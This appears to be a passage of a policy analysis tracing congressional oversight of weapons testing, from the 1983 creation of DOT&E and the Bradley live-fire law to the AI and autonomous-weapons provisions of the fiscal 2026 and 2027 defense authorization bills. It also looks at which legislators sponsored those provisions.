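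Members of the bipartisan Military Reform Caucus took up the complaint. In 1983 Senators David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, and William Roth, a Delaware Republican, led a campaign for a testing office that would report directly to the defense secretary and to Congress. The Pentagon opposed the idea, arguing that it already had enough oversight. Congress created the office, DOT&E, anyway, and the Pentagon then took about a year and a half to install the first director.

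Pryor was also leading the Senate opposition to new nerve gas weapons, even though the Army planned to make them at an arsenal in Pine Bluff, in his home state of Arkansas. His opposition suggests that legislators don't simply follow local jobs.

Legislators can also support a general rule about testing more easily than a finding against one weapon. When Congress voted for the testing office, nobody knew which weapons it would criticize, so few members had a factory to protect from it. The same is mostly true of AI today, since the suppliers' largest plants are still unfinished. Members may find it harder to vote for strict tests once thousands of their constituents make machines that could fail those tests.

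### The Bradley and the live-fire law

The Bradley is an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle. In the early 1980s the Army was buying thousands of Bradleys from FMC, which had a plant in San Jose, California. Soldiers rode beside fuel, ammunition and missiles, behind aluminum armor that antitank weapons could pierce. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the Pentagon's test office, wanted to fire such weapons at fully loaded Bradleys to learn what would happen to the people inside.

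The Army preferred to start with more limited tests and feed the results into computer models. It reasonably argued that blowing up a loaded vehicle also destroys much of the evidence about how the damage spread. Burton thought the Army was avoiding an embarrassing result. In a 1993 memoir, he accused it of filling fuel tanks with water and choosing weak warheads. When his superiors tried to transfer him, members of the reform caucus objected, and he stayed in the job until 1986.

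That year Congress made live-fire testing a legal requirement. Before the military can buy a vehicle or aircraft of this kind in large numbers, testers must load one for combat and fire at it with the weapons it would probably face, focusing mainly on casualties among the people using it. The defense secretary can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress and explain how the Pentagon will assess the danger instead.

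The Army did fire at loaded Bradleys, then added armor, lined the interior to catch fragments and moved some of the ammunition. FMC kept building the vehicle, so legislators had stood up for soldiers against the Army without taking work away from San Jose. Congress reached a similar compromise over the Osprey 15 years later.

The Bradley is a weaker precedent for AI that mainly endangers civilians than for AI that can get American troops killed, such as drone boats and battlefield networks. Bradley crews came from districts all over the country, and their families could complain to a member of Congress. Most of the people whom targeting software might misidentify live abroad and have no representative in Congress.

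### Faster buying in the fiscal 2026 law

Two proposals shaped the buying reforms in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The SPEED Act came from Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat. It aimed to cut the time the Pentagon takes to approve a requirement from more than two years to five months or less. The FoRGED Act came from Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and would have repealed hundreds of legal requirements. Both encouraged the Pentagon to buy more commercial products and to put one official in charge of each group of related programs.

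The final law drew on both. The committees' leaders called the result "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Reaches Deal on FY26 Defense Bill*. The House Armed Services Committee says in a summary that the law also codified President Trump's April 2025 order to speed up military purchasing. This makes the policy more durable, because a new president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to change a law.

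Wilson (2025) reports in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* that the bill passed both chambers by wide margins. The NDAA covers far more than buying rules, so the margins don't show how many members wanted these reforms. But the push for speed had support in both parties, since the senior Democrat on the House committee sponsored one of the two proposals.

The reforms left the 1980s testing laws in place, so they affect safety only indirectly, through looser requirements and tighter schedules.

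### What the same law asked for on AI

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 law. Many are meant to speed up the use of AI, but several add checks:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1513 | Report progress on security standards for AI contractors | June 2026 |
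| 1535 | Report on how to govern very advanced AI | January 2027 |
| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models | June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess its major AI systems | January 2028 |

The rule on waivers is part of a gradual effort by Congress to get more information about autonomous weapons. In fiscal 2024 Congress asked to be told of any change to the directive that requires senior reviews of these weapons. In fiscal 2025 it asked for yearly reports on the weapons that officials approve. The new waiver notices must be unclassified and include the reason for the waiver and its expected length. Because Congress receives them after the decision, they help it criticize a waiver but do not stop the weapon. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that officials need not send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

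The model assessments will be slow compared with Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting new models. The law also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so software that helps a small team choose targets could fall below the threshold. But the threshold keeps the work manageable, since the Pentagon has many minor programs.

The committee on very advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June, nearly three months after the deadline for creating it, the Pentagon had not publicly shown that the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

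In the law's section on security standards, Congress treated speed and safety as a trade-off, telling the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of protection against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI. Three weeks after the law, Hegseth decided that trade-off in favor of speed in his AI memorandum.

### The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it finished on June 10, 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with that company. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would:

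- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, a phrase from the existing directive that the Pentagon has never clearly defined;
- require designs that let people supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control;
- require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets;
- turn the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them;
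- make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
- ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The record of failures could fix a problem that led to deaths in the Osprey program, where officials did not share earlier findings about the gearbox. If a drone boat nearly hits a sailor but no one is hurt, there is no accident report. If the Navy had to record the near miss, the Army could learn about the fault before buying the same software.

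The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee was not trying to slow the technology down. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists an order to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed" near a request for security standards for the same agents. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Senate proposal would also allow a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, led by a four-star general.

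These aims are compatible in principle, because good tests give crews a reason to trust a weapon, and crews will use a weapon more if they trust it. The aims conflict when a test takes longer than a commander is willing to wait. The words "maximize uses" would then give the commander a legal argument for not waiting.

### Are the proposed rules stricter than current policy?

The committee's text largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced two days before the committee finished, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The committee's wording may differ on details, but the bill shows how such rules could work. In some respects they would be weaker than the directive:

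| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a weapon before formal development | Policy chief, research chief and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Research chief |
| Who approves it before fielding | Policy chief, acquisition chief and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Research chief, after consulting the vice chairman |
| What DOT&E must check | Systems under its oversight | Every covered system, however the Pentagon bought it |
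| Who can change the rules | The Pentagon | Congress |

The bill gives the decision to one official, whose main job is research and development. This resembles the arrangement Congress rejected in 1983, except that DOT&E would also have to check the weapon.

Putting the rules into law would still matter, because the executive branch can rewrite its own policy. On June 5, five days before the committee finished, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A law would limit how far those revisions could go, but a detailed one could soon be out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress make strict rules expire after a year or two, so that legislators have to revisit them.

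Under the Coons-Reed bill, an approval lasts three years and covers any "substantially similar variant". A supplier that released a new model every month could replace the software 36 times in that time. The bill partly addresses this by requiring further tests after changes, so that an update does not weaken a critical safety feature. How well this works would depend heavily on whether DOT&E had enough staff to order those tests and judge the results.

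The Pentagon's testing office probably could not handle the work the bill would give it. Hegseth has already halved the office's staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would add every covered AI system to its workload, including those bought under other transaction agreements. Unless Congress also pays for more testers, the office would have to approve many systems on little evidence or delay them.

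The new robotics command might also compete with it. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the Senate bill, says that the head of the command would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. If that is right, the officer responsible for getting these systems to the troops would also supervise their tests, much as the services supervised their own tests before 1983.

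The Coons-Reed bill also requires troops to consistently monitor deployed autonomous weapons. A drone that flies through enemy jamming may lose contact with its operator, which is one of the main reasons to make it autonomous. The bill therefore allows a weapon without continuous monitoring if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary must first notify the four congressional defense committees, and the exception applies only if none of them objects within 30 days.

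This would give Congress a direct say over individual autonomous weapons, which it does not have now. A committee could use it to stop a dangerous weapon. But a member could also use it to block a rival of a company in the member's district, or persuade colleagues not to object to a weapon made there. The power may be weaker than it looks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law, so a president could treat a committee's objection as advice.

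### Would the rules cover decision-support AI?

The Coons-Reed bill is unclear about software that recommends targets to a person. It requires reviews for any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as for autonomous weapons, which seems to include systems such as Palantir's Maven. But its exceptions include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven is one of these, because a person makes the decision and another machine fires the weapon.

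Other legislators have tried to close this gap. Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed the *HALO Act*, whose safety requirements would cover certain systems that use AI to prioritize or recommend targets. In the House, Don Beyer of Virginia, Tom Barrett of Michigan and Sara Jacobs of California introduced a bill that would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. The requirement would last five years and exempt missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

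Suppose software proposes 300 targets a day, 15 of them wrong, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each one. The checks would take 100 hours, or 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If the analysts caught four out of five mistakes, three wrong targets would remain instead of 15. That seems a small burden in most wars, although the delay could matter if the targets were moving missile launchers. The checks would also help less if the second source weren't independent, because an analyst who looks at the same blurred image as the software may make the same mistake.

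Even the broader proposals leave gaps in civilian protection, according to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026). The Senate committee also left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York to ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

### The House bill and the spending bill

The House's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, leaves much more to the Pentagon because it does not set the detailed tests and design rules of the Senate text. It would require the department to preserve human responsibility for the use of force and to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year, four times as long as Trump has already given it. The new policy would need procedures to identify which commanders or operators authorize, supervise and end each use, which would make it harder to blame the machine after a mistake.

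The difference fits a wider pattern that Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, which finds the House bill more favorable to industry and the Senate bill more rigid. The Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set goals. Yet both chambers worry that the Pentagon has been too slow to use the flexible buying powers Congress gave it, so some of the Senate's demands are meant to make officials go faster.

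The Senate Appropriations Committee has the same complaint. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" and recommends about $92 billion more than the administration requested for priorities that include munitions, shipbuilding and drones. The committee's total is almost the same as the President's, so cuts elsewhere would presumably pay for the increase.

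The Senate's NDAA would also authorize an increase of more than $1 billion for uncrewed ships and boats, a year after the Navy's accidents with drone boats. According to PRIA, it would bar the Air Force from shrinking its fleet of MQ-9 Reapers before October 2031, except for losses and damage. The Reaper is General Atomics' larger successor to the Predator. Congress once used such bars to protect crewed spy planes against drones, and may now be protecting an older drone against newer ones. Neither provision proves a local motive, since commanders have used Reapers heavily and the Navy wants more uncrewed vessels.

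### Where the negotiations stand

None of these AI rules had clearly become law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July because they opposed the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported. The vote to take it up failed 50 to 46. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22.

In September POGO (2026) expected negotiators from the two chambers to start work on a single text, with the Senate possibly using its committee's draft. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two separate bills. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to the House bill but to no agreed version. A deal could come quickly, since last year's negotiators finished in early December and Trump signed the law on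 December 18.

Outside groups have tried to influence the result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both Armed Services committees in early October. Two weeks later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged negotiators to include "robust guardrails".

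A general statement that humans are responsible for the use of force is most likely to survive negotiations, because both bills contain one. The Senate's detailed reviews and tests are less likely to survive. House negotiators could accept them, weaken them, or propose their own order for the Pentagon to write a new policy instead. Negotiators could also drop the whole subject to save time.

Disputes unrelated to AI could delay or block the rules. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans arranged to attach a voter identification bill to the NDAA. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that bill reached him.

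The defense budget is also unsettled. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on November 23 that Senator Coons expected defense spending to end up closer to $1 trillion, below the $1.15 trillion in the Senate committee's bill. A smaller budget would increase competition for funding between AI and older weapons.

### Who is behind the safety provisions?

Democrats wrote most of them:

| Main sponsors | Party | What they proposed |
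|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Democrats | Reviews, tests and banned uses, the basis of the Senate text |
| Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia | Democrats | A definition of "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Schiff | Democrat | Safety rules that also cover AI recommending targets |
| Gillibrand | Democrat | A ban on AI choosing nuclear targets |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Two Democrats and a Republican | Checks on AI-generated targets |

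Sen. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* defines that responsibility partly as a commander's or operator's ability to understand, supervise and stop a weapon. The committee adopted much of the bill, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit him with adding the provision.

Party is only part of the explanation. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed language into its draft. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Democrats have a political reason to restrict a Pentagon run by a Republican president. But in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, three Democrats and a Republican proposed the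 ban on AI launching nuclear weapons.

The recorded votes are almost useless for finding out who opposes the AI rules. The Senate committee put the rules in the main text of its bill, so members did not have to vote on them separately, and the votes on the whole bill were mostly about Iran. Senate Democrats blocked a bill containing safety rules that their own colleagues had written, so a researcher who counted that vote as opposition to AI safety would mistake supporters of the rules for opponents.

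A seat on an Armed Services committee does not clearly predict support for tighter safety checks. Among the supporters, Reed, Kelly and Gillibrand sit on the Senate committee and Jacobs sits on the House committee, but Schiff and Beyer sit on neither. Committee members also write many of the defense bills, including those that loosen the rules. Wicker and Rogers, who led the push for faster buying, chair the two committees.

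Local industry does not clearly explain members' positions on safety rules either. Schiff and Jacobs sponsored such rules even though California, which they both represent, has more leading AI companies than any other state. Jacobs's district also includes part of San Diego, where General Atomics is based. Reed's state is due to get an Anduril factory. But a member could support both the rules and a local company, since some AI companies may welcome clear rules, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

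No study appears to have tested whether party, committee seats or local AI jobs predict members' positions on these provisions, which are only six months old. A researcher could start by comparing the sponsors and cosponsors of each bill with other members of the same party, using data on local AI contracts and campaign donations. The private negotiations over the final text would reveal more, because a member can weaken a testing rule there without casting a vote, but few records of those negotiations exist.
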